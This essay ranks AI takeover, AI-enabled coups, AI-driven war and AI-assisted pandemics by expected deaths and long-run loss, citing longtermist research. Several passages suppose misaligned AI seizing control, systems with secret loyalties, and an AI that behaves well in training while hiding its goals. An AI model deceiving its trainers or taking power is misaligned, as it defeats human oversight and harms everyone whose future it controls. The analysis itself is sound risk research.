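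The conclusion doesn't depend on settling other galaxies. In 2013 Bostrom gave a much lower figure of 10¹⁶ lives, which assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years and that each lives for a century. With that figure, the gap between Parfit's two wars is more than a million times the gap between peace and the 99% war. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

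Utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view can't use this arithmetic, and Bostrom considers their case separately. If nobody now alive will live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. That would be a huge disaster, but roughly on the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important without outweighing everything else. But Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension in our lifetimes below 1%, and the benefits to anyone who received it could be astronomical. Person-affecting utilitarians would then have to weigh safety against speed, a trade-off Bostrom modelled in 2026, while total utilitarians can put safety first.

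### Whether people share Parfit's judgement

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They showed people three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Most people ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Those people then said whether the difference in badness was larger between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

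The main study randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. One asked it plainly. Two were meant to weaken people's focus on the victims, one by replacing humans with zebras and the other by having the catastrophe leave people sterile instead of killing them. Another reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it didn't go extinct. The last said that unless everybody died, humanity would have a wonderful future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who thought the gap between 80% and 100% was larger.

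| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

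Parfit was right about most people's first answer. The large shift in the other versions suggests that many of them had not been thinking about the future at all, as Schubert and colleagues conclude. The researchers also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit.

The experiment can't show how much of the remaining disagreement is about ethics. Participants who got the reminder read only that survivors might recover, so someone who doubted it could still choose the first gap for purely factual reasons. Those who got the version with the wonderful future read that humanity does recover, that the future is very long and that it is better in every way. Any of those three additions could have changed people's minds. Even with all three, roughly a quarter of the British sample and a third of the American one still thought the deaths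 of the first 80% were worse than the loss of a superb future. They may be the people with truly person-affecting intuitions. The column for existential-risk supporters is based on only 65 answers.

Newer surveys found the same mixture of concern and restraint. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report that about 70% of participants in both the United States and China thought extinction within a century would be bad. One of the reasons Americans endorsed most strongly was the loss of all human progress, which is close to what Parfit's second group would say. Yet Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight social issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said the chance would need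 to be 30% for preventing it to become the top priority.

Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying an event's probability by its size, then told them to use the method when answering questions about extinction. The training made no difference to how highly they prioritised it. They may have been unable to transfer the lesson, or may never have agreed that the stakes were so large. Either way, a ranking by expected long-run loss uses reasoning that most people don't apply to extinction even after being taught it.

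### The ranking by long-run loss

A longtermist who holds the total view can rank the four events by their expected long-run loss, P × L.

| Event by 2050 (illustrative) | L | P × L, main inputs | P × L, low-takeover inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 80% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Power grab | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| AI-driven great-power war | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

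With the main inputs, the takeover scores 160 times as high as the pandemic, up from 10 times when only deaths counted. It would still outrank the pandemic at a probability of about 0.06%. It needs a probability of 2.5% to outrank the power grab, so it drops to second place with the low-takeover inputs.

The takeover's lead over the pandemic jumps from a factor of 10 to 160 because of the assumption that only about one pandemic in 200 would end civilisation for good. With the L of about 8% implied by the biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament, the pandemic would score 0.8%, and the lead would shrink back to a factor of 10. The pandemic would then rank above war but below the power grab, which it would overtake only with an L above 20%.

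How long recovery takes hardly matters on this view, because a dark age of 10,000 years would take up only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future. The kind of civilisation the survivors build matters much more. If a war left behind a civilisation that was permanently 5% worse, perhaps because the generals who ran the emergency never gave up power, the loss from that alone would be more than twice the 2% in the table. Nobody knows whether such effects would last, but someone who thinks they would has good reason to rank war higher than the example does.

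### What a takeover would leave behind

Parfit's two wars differ in whether they leave any future at all. If a takeover would instead be the "catastrophe of replacement" that Barnett describes, Parfit's comparison is of little use in assessing it.

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (May 2026), Hutchinson asked why people who care about the far future had turned towards dangers such as extreme concentrations of power. To Hutchinson, extinction seems the clearest case of an event with lasting effects, while the effects of most attempts to shape the distant future fade. MacAskill, who made the case for strong longtermism with Greaves, replied that the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars is "really low", below 1%. MacAskill put the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value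 of Earth's civilisation above 50%, though the difficulty of predicting so far ahead lowers that figure somewhat.

The 1% figure does not count AI takeovers, because MacAskill expects AI systems to spread to other star systems in essentially every world where they disempower humanity. The figure therefore doesn't imply that he thinks a takeover is unlikely. Like Greenblatt, he thinks AI systems would give up almost nothing by sparing people, and he puts the chance that the human species would survive past 2100 after a takeover at perhaps 80% or more.

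MacAskill's estimate also assumes that if a pandemic killed everybody, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. That is harder to assess. Evolution would have a billion years, but it has produced such a species only once that we know of. A reply to Hutchinson raised the danger of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which many species might have no defence against. If it wiped out most complex life along with us, a new technological species would be less likely to evolve. AI would not necessarily carry on either. As a commenter on Barnett's essay points out, if a bioweapon killed everyone before AI systems could maintain themselves, the power stations would soon fail and the AI systems would stop. So an engineered pandemic, which ranks last in the table, is closer to Parfit's third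 outcome than a takeover is.

In the example, all of the takeover's 8% comes from the judgement that AI systems would make worse use of the future than people would, and none from the universe being left empty. Let v be the value of a future that AI systems run after a takeover, as a share of the value of one in which people stay in charge. Then L = 1 − v, and the example's L of 80% assumes that v is 20%. Greenblatt thinks that about a quarter of takeovers would cause human extinction, but whether people survive makes little difference to this calculation unless the survivors would have some say in what happens.

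| Value of the AI-run future (v) | Takeover's L | Takeover's P × L, main inputs | Takeover's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% | First |
| 20% | 80% | 8% | First |
| 80% | 20% | 2% | Tied with the power grab |
| 95% | 5% | 0.5% | Second |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | Last |
| 120% | −20% | −2% | A gain, not a loss |

The takeover still ranks above the pandemic unless the AI-run future is at least 99.5% as good as one that people run. Denkenberger made a similar point in reply to Barnett. The two futures are very unlikely to have almost exactly the same value, so a takeover very probably has enormous long-run effects, for better or worse.

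The phrase "for better or worse" is the weak point. Someone who thinks an AI-run future is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as a human-run one has an average v of 100%, and so an expected long-run loss of zero. They would still consider a takeover one of the most important events in history, and would have strong reasons to postpone it until they knew more. But they couldn't rank it first by long-run loss without some reason to expect AI systems to do worse than people.

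### Whether AI systems would be worse heirs

The simplest reason would be that AI systems feel nothing. On the total view, a galaxy full of machines without experiences is worth no more than an empty one, and Bostrom has called such a future "a Disneyland without children". Barnett replies that this objection assumes, without justification, that biology has some special quality that computers can't reproduce. But L can be large even if we aren't confident that machines can't be conscious. If their future would otherwise be as good as ours, an even chance that they lack experiences brings v down to 50% at most. If a conscious AI civilisation were also only 40% as good as a human one, v would be the example's 20%. A commenter on Barnett's essay raises the possibility that AI minds might be conscious but very unlike ours, such as brief bursts of experience with no continuing self, which would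 be hard to value.

Another reason is that AI systems might want the wrong things. Barnett's earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, suggests that people picture a machine that turns the universe into paperclips and then assume that any AI with its own goals would be about as bad. Actual systems learn from human writing and may pick up much of what people value. The essay quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that many people think we should be happy for "our AI descendants", whatever they choose to do. Christiano did not share this intuition, which he thought came from comparing AI systems to our children, when they might just as easily resemble the companies we create.

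Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable, where an aligned AI is one that tries to do what its operators want. By that definition, an unaligned AI could be good, and an aligned one could serve a tyrant. He considered whether it might be better to hand the universe to an AI that had grown out of a simulated civilisation than to run a 10% risk of extinction. One reader replied that you would only make that trade if you hoped the AI's values were close to ours, in which case it is aligned in the sense that matters. This is a fair point, but it supports Christiano's case as much as it weakens it. If values are what count, people have to judge each possible successor by its values, and human successors might not have good ones.

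*Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias* (JKM, 2026) argues that longtermists in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have assumed without saying so that humans are special. JKM argues that people keep animals in factory farms on an immense scale and might do the same to digital minds, while current AI systems are generally nicer than people. JKM admits that an AI that is nice in training may not stay nice after it has taken over. This is a large concession, because such an AI would by definition have seized power against its developers' intentions, which is a reason to doubt its good character.

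If JKM's doubts about humanity are right, the ranking has a more basic problem, because L is a share of the future's expected value and makes sense only if that value is positive. Mogensen notes that Parfit, near the end of his life, said only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Someone who expects a human future to contain more suffering than happiness would think extinction better in the long run, however terrible for the people it killed, and would need a different ranking altogether.

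Mogensen describes a better reason for wanting people to stay in charge. We might care about humanity's survival because of the values that will govern the future. Many of our present values are surely mistaken, but people who start from them can argue and correct their mistakes. On this view our descendants may become very strange, perhaps even minds running on computers, as long as they change for reasons we could endorse. AI systems that people deliberately chose as successors after long reflection might pass this test. Systems that took control by force would fail it, whatever they were like, though they might happen to produce a good future.

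People who want to conserve humanity itself, as something that already exists and has value, can ignore most of this argument. They would see human extinction as a great loss even if equally happy and wise beings took our place. Whether people survive a takeover therefore matters a great deal to them, though not on the total view.

### If people would lose control anyway

Barnett replied to Denkenberger that preventing a takeover might only postpone it. If people were bound to lose control to AI eventually, stopping one takeover would extend human control by perhaps a few decades or centuries, which is negligible on a scale of billions of years. The futures with and without that takeover would then be almost the same, whichever was better.

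Denkenberger replied that this requires near certainty, and the arithmetic mostly supports him. Suppose an AI-run future is worth 20% of one in which people stay in control permanently, and that if people prevent a takeover, there is still a 99% chance that AI takes control later. Preventing the takeover then leads to a future worth 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 20% = 20.8%, compared with 20% if they fail. L falls from 80% to about 4%, and the takeover's score falls to about 0.4%. That is below the power grab's score, if that stays at 2%, but still four times the score for war. War would overtake it only if the chance of losing control later were above about 99.7%, which few people could claim to know.

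### If the future is short anyway

All of these figures depend on the future being vastly valuable. Thorstad objects that its value may be much smaller if humanity faces many risks, particularly if each century brings new ones. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a high level of existential risk tends to make reducing that risk less valuable. People who worry about existential risk tend to think it is high, and they usually take this as a reason to think that reducing it is enormously valuable.

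In a simple model, the risk of extinction is the same in every century. Eliminating the risk for this century alone is then worth one extra century of civilisation, however high the risk is. If the risk is 20%, humanity can expect to last about five centuries, and eliminating this century's risk avoids a 20% chance of losing them. If the risk is 1%, humanity can expect to last 100 centuries, and eliminating this century's risk avoids a 1% chance of losing them. With ten billion people alive at a time, one century amounts to about 12 billion lives, which is more than the number of people alive today but far fewer than 10¹⁶. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a full century if the risk is 1% but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%, so each point is worth less when the risk is higher.

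Longtermists can escape this result if the danger is temporary. Under the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Ord holds a version of this hypothesis, arguing that humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before the wisdom to survive with that power, and that this can't go on for more than a few centuries. In *High risk low reward*, Thorstad does not think the evidence for the hypothesis is good. Ord's argument does show that the present level of risk can't last very long, but the period of high risk could end in extinction just as easily as in safety.

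Many people expect space settlement to provide the safety, since a disaster on one planet would not reach the others. Rendall (2024) discusses this possibility in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, and accepts that without such a way out, reducing one risk achieves little because the others would still destroy us. Distance might not protect settlers from a hostile superintelligence, which could travel too. One reply to Hutchinson points out that if settling space makes humanity nearly impossible to destroy, it may do the same for the settlers' ideas and institutions, good or bad.

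Most of the future's expected size can come from a small chance that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century and a 10% chance that it soon falls to 0.01%, which would let humanity last about a million years. Humanity's expected future is then roughly 1,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the optimistic scenario. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) restates the argument that Thorstad opposes, which starts from a future with as many as 10⁵² people, so even a far smaller chance of reaching it would dominate the average. Some people will find it absurd to let an unlikely scenario settle the matter.

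Thorstad's objection affects the size of the stakes more than the ranking of the four events, because L is a share of the future, and a smaller future shrinks every event's loss in proportion. A smaller future also makes the deaths of people alive today matter more by comparison. If the future lasted only five centuries, it would contain about 60 billion lives. Expected deaths plus expected lost future lives, each counted as one life, would then total 5.2 billion for the takeover with the main inputs, 1.2 billion for the power grab, 140 million for war and 70 million for the pandemic. The order is the same as before, but the takeover's lead over the pandemic falls from a factor of 160 to about 74. Someone who accepts Thorstad's bleakest assumptions but still counts future people would therefore rank the four events as a longtermist does, though they would be much less sure that preventing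 any of them matters more than everything else.

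## Valuing entrenched power and locked-in values

In the worked example, a power grab is the least deadly of the four events, yet on the main inputs only a takeover scores higher by long-run loss. The example sets L for a power grab at 40%, which combines a 50% chance that the regime becomes permanent with an 80% loss of the future's value if it does. This figure does not depend on the 80 million deaths. A dictatorship that killed that many people and fell after a century would barely reduce the value of a billion-year future, while one that killed nobody but never fell could remove nearly all of that value. People who have thought hard about the subject disagree about both the 50% and the 80%.

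*Value lock-in* is a state in which the values or rulers that shape the future become nearly impossible to change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill borrows a more careful definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world locks in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Values lock in globally when powerful actors might have adopted many different values, but from then on all hold values from a much smaller set that they are very unlikely to leave. A dictatorship could rewrite its laws every year and still meet this definition. MacAskill also requires that the effect change the expected value of the future, a condition that matters for L.

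### Rulers who can do without other people

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fire and officials to carry out orders, and some of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could free a ruler from this dependence. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the interviewer asked why arms manufacturers, who have all the weapons, never stage coups. Davidson knew of no case and gave two reasons. The weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the armed forces and committed to the rule of law, and the several manufacturers would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. There could also be fewer suppliers, since perhaps only one, two or three companies will have the most powerful AI. If a single project's AI systems made all of a country's military systems, whoever controlled that project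 could use the whole force for a coup.

The danger comes from AI systems that are openly loyal to one person, systems with secret loyalties, and one group having exclusive access to the most capable systems. Davidson thinks open loyalty could be enough for a head of state to seize power. Suppose the United States rushes AI into its armed forces during a confrontation with China, and the president says that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. The president overrules critics who object that this makes a coup possible. The president can then take power with little violence, ignoring one legal limit after another while machines disperse protesters and AI systems replace officials who will not cooperate. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control over the military, but its text has no provision for a robot army, and Davidson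 is not confident that a court would find one illegal.

The other routes are more speculative. Someone with exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist would mainly use it to get loyal systems installed elsewhere. The idea that they could use it to stage a coup directly, perhaps with weapons from automated factories, depends on bolder claims about what superintelligence could do. A coup by an AI company has few precedents beyond rich American firms meddling in small, poor countries.

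Davidson points out that a president who staged a coup with an AI army, wrongly believing it was loyal, would then lose power to it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks this quite likely, because plotters have to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. This could weaken the claim that power grabs kill almost nobody. If a quarter of them ended in an AI takeover with the example's death toll, the average D of a power grab would be about 13%, and its expected deaths would rise from 4 million to about 53 million, more than the pandemic's. L would rise only from 40% to 50%. A ranker who counts these cases as power grabs has to remove them from the probability of takeover to avoid counting them twice.

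### From ten years to forever

Seizing power is easier than keeping it. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake. After she died in 1558, her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass, executed Catholics and undid much of what Mary had tried to make permanent. Rulers die, their successors want something else, subjects rebel, inventions upset the balance of power and foreign armies invade. MacAskill argues that technology could weaken every one of these causes of change.

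Death is the simplest limit on how long a ruler can hold power. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, or to train an AI that closely imitated him, copies of him that never aged could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Medicine that stopped ageing would also let a ruler stay in office beyond a normal lifespan.

A ruler who doesn't want to live forever could leave an AI to enforce the rules. MacAskill, following Finnveden and colleagues, describes how a dominant power might do this. It would train an AI to understand a constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. It would build all police and military machines to obey that constitution and to stop anyone from building machines that don't. It would store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all. As later versions learn and change, it would reload the original to check that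 they have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's machines would obey.

Rebellion might disappear because nobody wanted to rebel. Most future minds will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose what they care about. With enough technology, parents or governments might choose children's preferences too. A regime would not need to watch citizens who were certain never to turn against it. The same tools could entrench values without a dictator. People could make their own faith or party loyalty unshakeable, or a well-meaning generation could build its moral mistakes into all later generations.

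New inventions would stop upsetting the order once there was little left to invent. Outside rivals could still threaten it, but early control of space could be decisive against them. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill notes that a country or company that seized unclaimed resources in the solar system might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. It could then outgrow everyone else without fighting them. The United States might start with a large lead. On a Forethought podcast, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discussed the prospect that SpaceX could give it around 99% of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case their first owners could keep them indefinitely, whether they arrived first or won them at auction.

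A regime doesn't need to have any of this in place on the day of the coup. MacAskill uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for a regime that is secure for ten years, uses those years to secure itself for another twenty, and uses those to secure another forty. Suppose a regime has a 30% chance of falling in its first decade, 15% in the next 20 years, 7.5% in the 40 years after that, and so on. Its chance of lasting forever is about 51%, close to the example's one-half. If the risk stayed at 30% in every period, the regime would have less than a 3% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and would eventually fall. A regime can therefore become permanent without being secure at the start, but it has to become safer quickly, as in the first case, where the yearly risk falls about fourfold from one period to the next.

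History is good evidence that rulers would try to lock in their power or values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars of southern France killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million. There is less historical evidence that rulers would succeed, since foreign armies ended Hitler's regime after twelve years and Pol Pot's after less than four. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. But this analogy shows only that values could become permanent despite having changed in the past, and the case that they would depends on technologies that nobody has built.

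### The doubt that anything but extinction lasts

Hutchinson has the intuition that little except extinction has lasting effects. Immortal rulers might make other effects last, but technological breakthroughs have often overturned the powerful, and advanced AI would bring an unusual number of them. Hutchinson also wonders whether longtermists came to worry about concentrated power partly for social reasons, such as the alarming behaviour of particular companies and the appeal of a cause that unites people who find extinction far-fetched. But Hutchinson doubts that the intuition deserves much trust, because it comes from a world without superintelligence. Hutchinson therefore ends up giving risks like power grabs somewhat more weight than before.

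Ben Millwood replied that extinction isn't obviously different. Unless the time of perils ends, preventing extinction this decade only postpones it, so the benefit also fades over time, as Hutchinson had already conceded in the post. If space settlement ends the danger, it may preserve institutions as well as people.

An entrenched regime could be permanent, as extinction is, but it is reasonable to think this less likely, though not nearly impossible. Extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it, whereas a regime has to keep reproducing itself in every settlement, and settlers could abandon their emperor while their species survived.

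MacAskill challenges the sceptics' consistency. Calling an AI takeover bad for the long run means judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than ours, and someone who thinks such judgements are hopeless for a dictatorship has no obvious right to make them about machines. In the example, a sceptic who accepted this would set L to zero for both the takeover and the power grab. War would then rank first, with its score of 0.1%, and the pandemic second. Even those scores would shrink, because MacAskill expects another species to rebuild civilisation after us and gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if none did. Together, these possibilities could cut the long-run value of preventing extinction by about 75%. Few people who put misaligned AI first would accept the resulting list, and they can avoid it only by allowing some predictions about who will govern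 well.

Vasco Grilo raised a different problem, using the example of the European Union's ban on keeping hens in battery cages. Even if the ban lasted forever, campaigners would only have brought forward something that was coming anyway, perhaps by three to ten years. Similarly, stopping a coup might leave the way open for the next one. The conclusion of the worked example withstands much of this objection. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, without the power grab, somebody later imposes an equally bad permanent regime. The future that the power grab threatens is then worth less, but L falls only from 40% to about 33%. With a 90% chance, L falls to about 14% and the score to 0.7%, which is still seven times the score for war. The power grab would be unimportant only if some such regime were nearly certain to come anyway.

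One commenter also suggested in the replies that the values of the first missions to other galaxies would lock in. Hutchinson answered that later, faster probes might overtake the early ones. But if the first missions travelled at close to the speed of light, nothing could overtake them by much. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small craft at that speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

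### How good the future would have been

The rest of L depends on what a permanent regime would replace. MacAskill expects the ordinary future to fall far short of what is possible, and with Philip Trammell sets out a simple model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025):

value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing.

*Surviving* (S) is the probability that nothing this century makes the future almost worthless. *Flourishing* (F) is how good we should expect the future to be if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

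*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives an example, close to MacAskill's own views, in which the chance of survival (S) is 80% and surviving futures are worth on average 10% of the best feasible one (F). Overall, the future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as ensuring survival. The possible gains are (1 − S) × F from survival and S × (1 − F) from flourishing, so there is more to gain from flourishing whenever S is larger than F. MacAskill noted in the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that if F is 10%, this holds as long as existential risk this century is below 90%.

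The conclusion follows from the numbers, but the 10% is debatable. Someone who thinks most surviving futures would be nearly as good as possible would reach the opposite conclusion. The model also compares completely solving two problems, which nobody can do, and does not estimate how much any real effort could change F.

The 72 points do not measure how much power grabs matter. In the worked example, the risk of a power grab reduces the future's expected value by 2%. If that value would otherwise be 10% of the best feasible future, preventing every power grab raises it from 9.8% to 10%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all of the shortfall would remain because of less obvious failures, such as mistaken ethics or the neglect of digital minds.

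The line between surviving and flourishing also does not separate misaligned AI from human tyranny. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as almost worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. In the example, an AI-run future is worth 20% as much as a human-run one. If the human-run future is worth 10% of the best, the AI-run one is worth 2%, which is twenty times the cut-off, so the takeover counts as surviving but flourishing badly.

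MacAskill and Trammell add that a world that needs saving may be worth less than the average world. Suppose a well-run world has an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, a badly run one has an F of 1% and a 38% risk, and we are equally likely to live in either. If we have just averted a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, and the expected F falls from 10% to 1.9%. The same reasoning seems to apply to a world that has just averted a coup, so it gives no reason to prefer preventing coups to preventing extinction.

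A model in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) helps explain how a regime under which people live comfortably could still destroy most of the future's value. It assumes that a surviving humanity has a 10% chance of a near-best future and that any other future is worth only 1% as much, so the expected value is 10.9% of the best. A permanent ruler with no chance of producing a near-best future would reduce that to 1%, destroying about 91% of the expected value. A ruler with a 5% chance would destroy about 45%, and one with the usual 10% chance would destroy nothing. On these assumptions, a permanent regime is bad roughly in proportion to how much it lowers the chance of a near-best future.

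MacAskill expects a global dictator to greatly reduce the value of the long-run future. The people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Moral progress often comes from having to answer opponents, which a dictator need never do, and rule by one person's values leaves no room for bargains between people with different moral views. However, a dictator might reflect carefully, take advice from superintelligent AI or give up power, and free societies have also kept slaves and built factory farms.

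### A human ruler or a misaligned AI

Davidson goes further in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first published in January 2025, and leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, while companies reward AI systems for being helpful and kind and can monitor them far more closely. This compares the average person with the average AI, and neither would seize the world. Davidson accepts that an AI that did so would be one whose training had gone badly wrong. But the failure would mainly be in training it to accept human control, and its other values might still be fairly good. A person who seized the world would probably be self-obsessed, and could also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI.

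Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. Future AI systems will learn much more from automated tasks that reward results. This produces drives, such as finishing on time or avoiding anything unnecessary, that could lead an AI to waste much of the future. And a dictator who already had everything would have less reason to be cruel.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disputed the premise that AI values would be good. One pointed out that networks trained by trial and error routinely learn goals different from the ones their trainers wanted. Another argued that a system clever enough to take over would behave perfectly in training whatever its goals were, so good behaviour in training reveals little about them. For people who expect alignment to be hard, a takeover would mean that alignment had failed, so today's polite chatbots are poor evidence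 of the values an AI would have after taking over.

The commenters also disagreed about what a human ruler would leave behind. One argued that a tyrant would keep some people alive, because almost nobody wants humanity extinct and most human desires involve other people, and that things can improve while people exist. Someone replied that a dictator with absolute power could replace everyone with more agreeable AI companions. Another commenter thought few tyrants would care what happened in distant galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well. Someone else answered that a power-seeker would send machines to collect resources from those galaxies rather than leave them to free settlers. The disagreement about galaxies matters most on the total view, because most of the future's value would be there. It depends on whether a tyrant would want to control distant places or only the people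 nearby, and I know of no evidence that settles this.

Davidson's view changes the ranking only if it is quite strong. The example assumes that a permanent dictator and a successful AI would each destroy 80% of the future's value. The takeover's L is twice as large only because half of the dictators eventually fall. The takeover is also twice as likely, so the power grab outranks it on the main inputs only if the power grab's L is more than twice the takeover's. If permanent dictators left a future with no value at all, the power grab's L would be 50%, and an AI-run future would have to be more than 75% as good as a free human one. Davidson expects AI systems to create a lot of value but also to waste large parts of the future, so it isn't clear that an AI-run future would be that good. When AXRP's interviewer asked how AI-enabled coups compare with other dangers, Davidson put them "maybe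 second behind AI takeover" in importance. This is compatible with Davidson's view, because importance also depends on how likely each event is.

### How far the disputed number moves the score

| L of a power grab (illustrative) | Chance that it is permanent, if a permanent regime destroys 80% | P × L | Rank, main inputs | Rank, low-takeover inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 0.1% | Tied with war for second | Tied with war for second |
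| 10% | 12.5% | 0.5% | Second | First |
| 40% | 50% | 2% | Second | First |
| 80% | 100% | 4% | Second | First |

Raising L from 10% to 80% raises the power grab's score from 0.5% to 4% but never changes its rank. On the main inputs, the takeover scores 8%, which is 16 times the power grab's score when L is 10% and twice its score when L is 80%. On the low-takeover inputs, the takeover scores 0.4%, so the power grab scores higher when L is above 8% and ties with the takeover when L is 8%.

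For the power grab to rank above the takeover on the main inputs, L would have to exceed 160%, which is possible only if a permanent regime could be worse than an empty universe. That isn't absurd, since MacAskill thinks a dictator with the usual traits is more likely than an average person to do things like torture enemies for entertainment. But even if every power grab became permanent, the average regime would have to be more than 60% as bad as a free future would be good.

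At the lower end, for war to rank equally, someone has to think that fewer than one regime in 40 would last. Davidson's comparison with bioterrorism suggests why the gap is so wide. Hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, most powerful people want to stop those who do, and it's hard for a pathogen to do so. By contrast, many people want power, AI will put a few of them in a good position to take more, and it isn't hard to imagine them keeping it.

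### What people alive now would lose

A power grab first harms the people who live through it. Besides causing deaths and perhaps withholding medicine, the ruler would take away their say in how they live, a loss that a count of life-years leaves out. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) says that rule by AI or by a small group of unelected people is not a good future "even if we are materially well off".

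One way to count this loss is to ask how much worse a year of life becomes under a ruler whom nobody can remove. Suppose the regime covers the whole world, kills 1% of people and makes every remaining year of the survivors' lives worth a fifth less. The harm to people alive today is then about the same as in a war that kills a fifth of them, leaving aside what the war's survivors suffer. The example gives the two events the same probability, so they rank equally. If each year were worth about 9% less instead, the regime would match the pandemic. To match the takeover's death toll, life under the regime would have to be worth nothing.

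A fifth may sound like a lot to people who live under authoritarian governments now and find much in their lives to enjoy. A power grab would also change less for them. But existing autocrats still need soldiers, officials and some public consent, which limits how badly they can treat people. A ruler with a loyal machine army would not have that limit. A coup confined to one country would harm people alive today far less, unless AI gave that country control over the others.

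The answer also depends on what makes a life go well. If the ruler could alter people's minds to make them content, someone who counts only how lives feel would see no loss, or even a gain. Someone who cares whether people run their own lives would think the alteration worse than the oppression it replaced, because they would no longer want their freedom back.

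## Turning the ranking of harms into priorities for action

In the worked example, a misaligned takeover is the worst risk by number of deaths, but a government with a billion dollars to spend might still save more lives by putting all of it into pandemic defence. A billion dollars removes only a small part of any of these risks. The size of that part varies because some problems have cheap solutions that nobody has funded, and others have no known solution.

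The *priority* of working on a risk is therefore

priority = expected harm × share of that harm removed per unit of effort.

The unit could be a billion dollars or a thousand researchers working for a year, as long as it is the same for every problem. The share has to be what the next unit would remove, because the first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest gains.

### How pandemic defence can come first

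With the main inputs, the expected death toll is 400 million for a takeover and 40 million for an AI-assisted pandemic. Suppose the next billion dollars would remove either 0.2% of the expected deaths from takeover or 3% of those from a pandemic. Spending it on preventing takeover would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and spending it on pandemic defence would save 1.2 million. Pandemic defence comes first because the money would remove 15 times as large a share of the expected deaths, which more than makes up for the smaller death toll. If the share were less than ten times as large, takeover would come first.

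Effort against pandemics could well achieve more than the same effort against the risks of superintelligence. People know how pathogens spread and which measures stop them, such as better masks and vaccines prepared in advance for the most dangerous families of viruses. Nobody knows what would reliably make a superintelligence safe.

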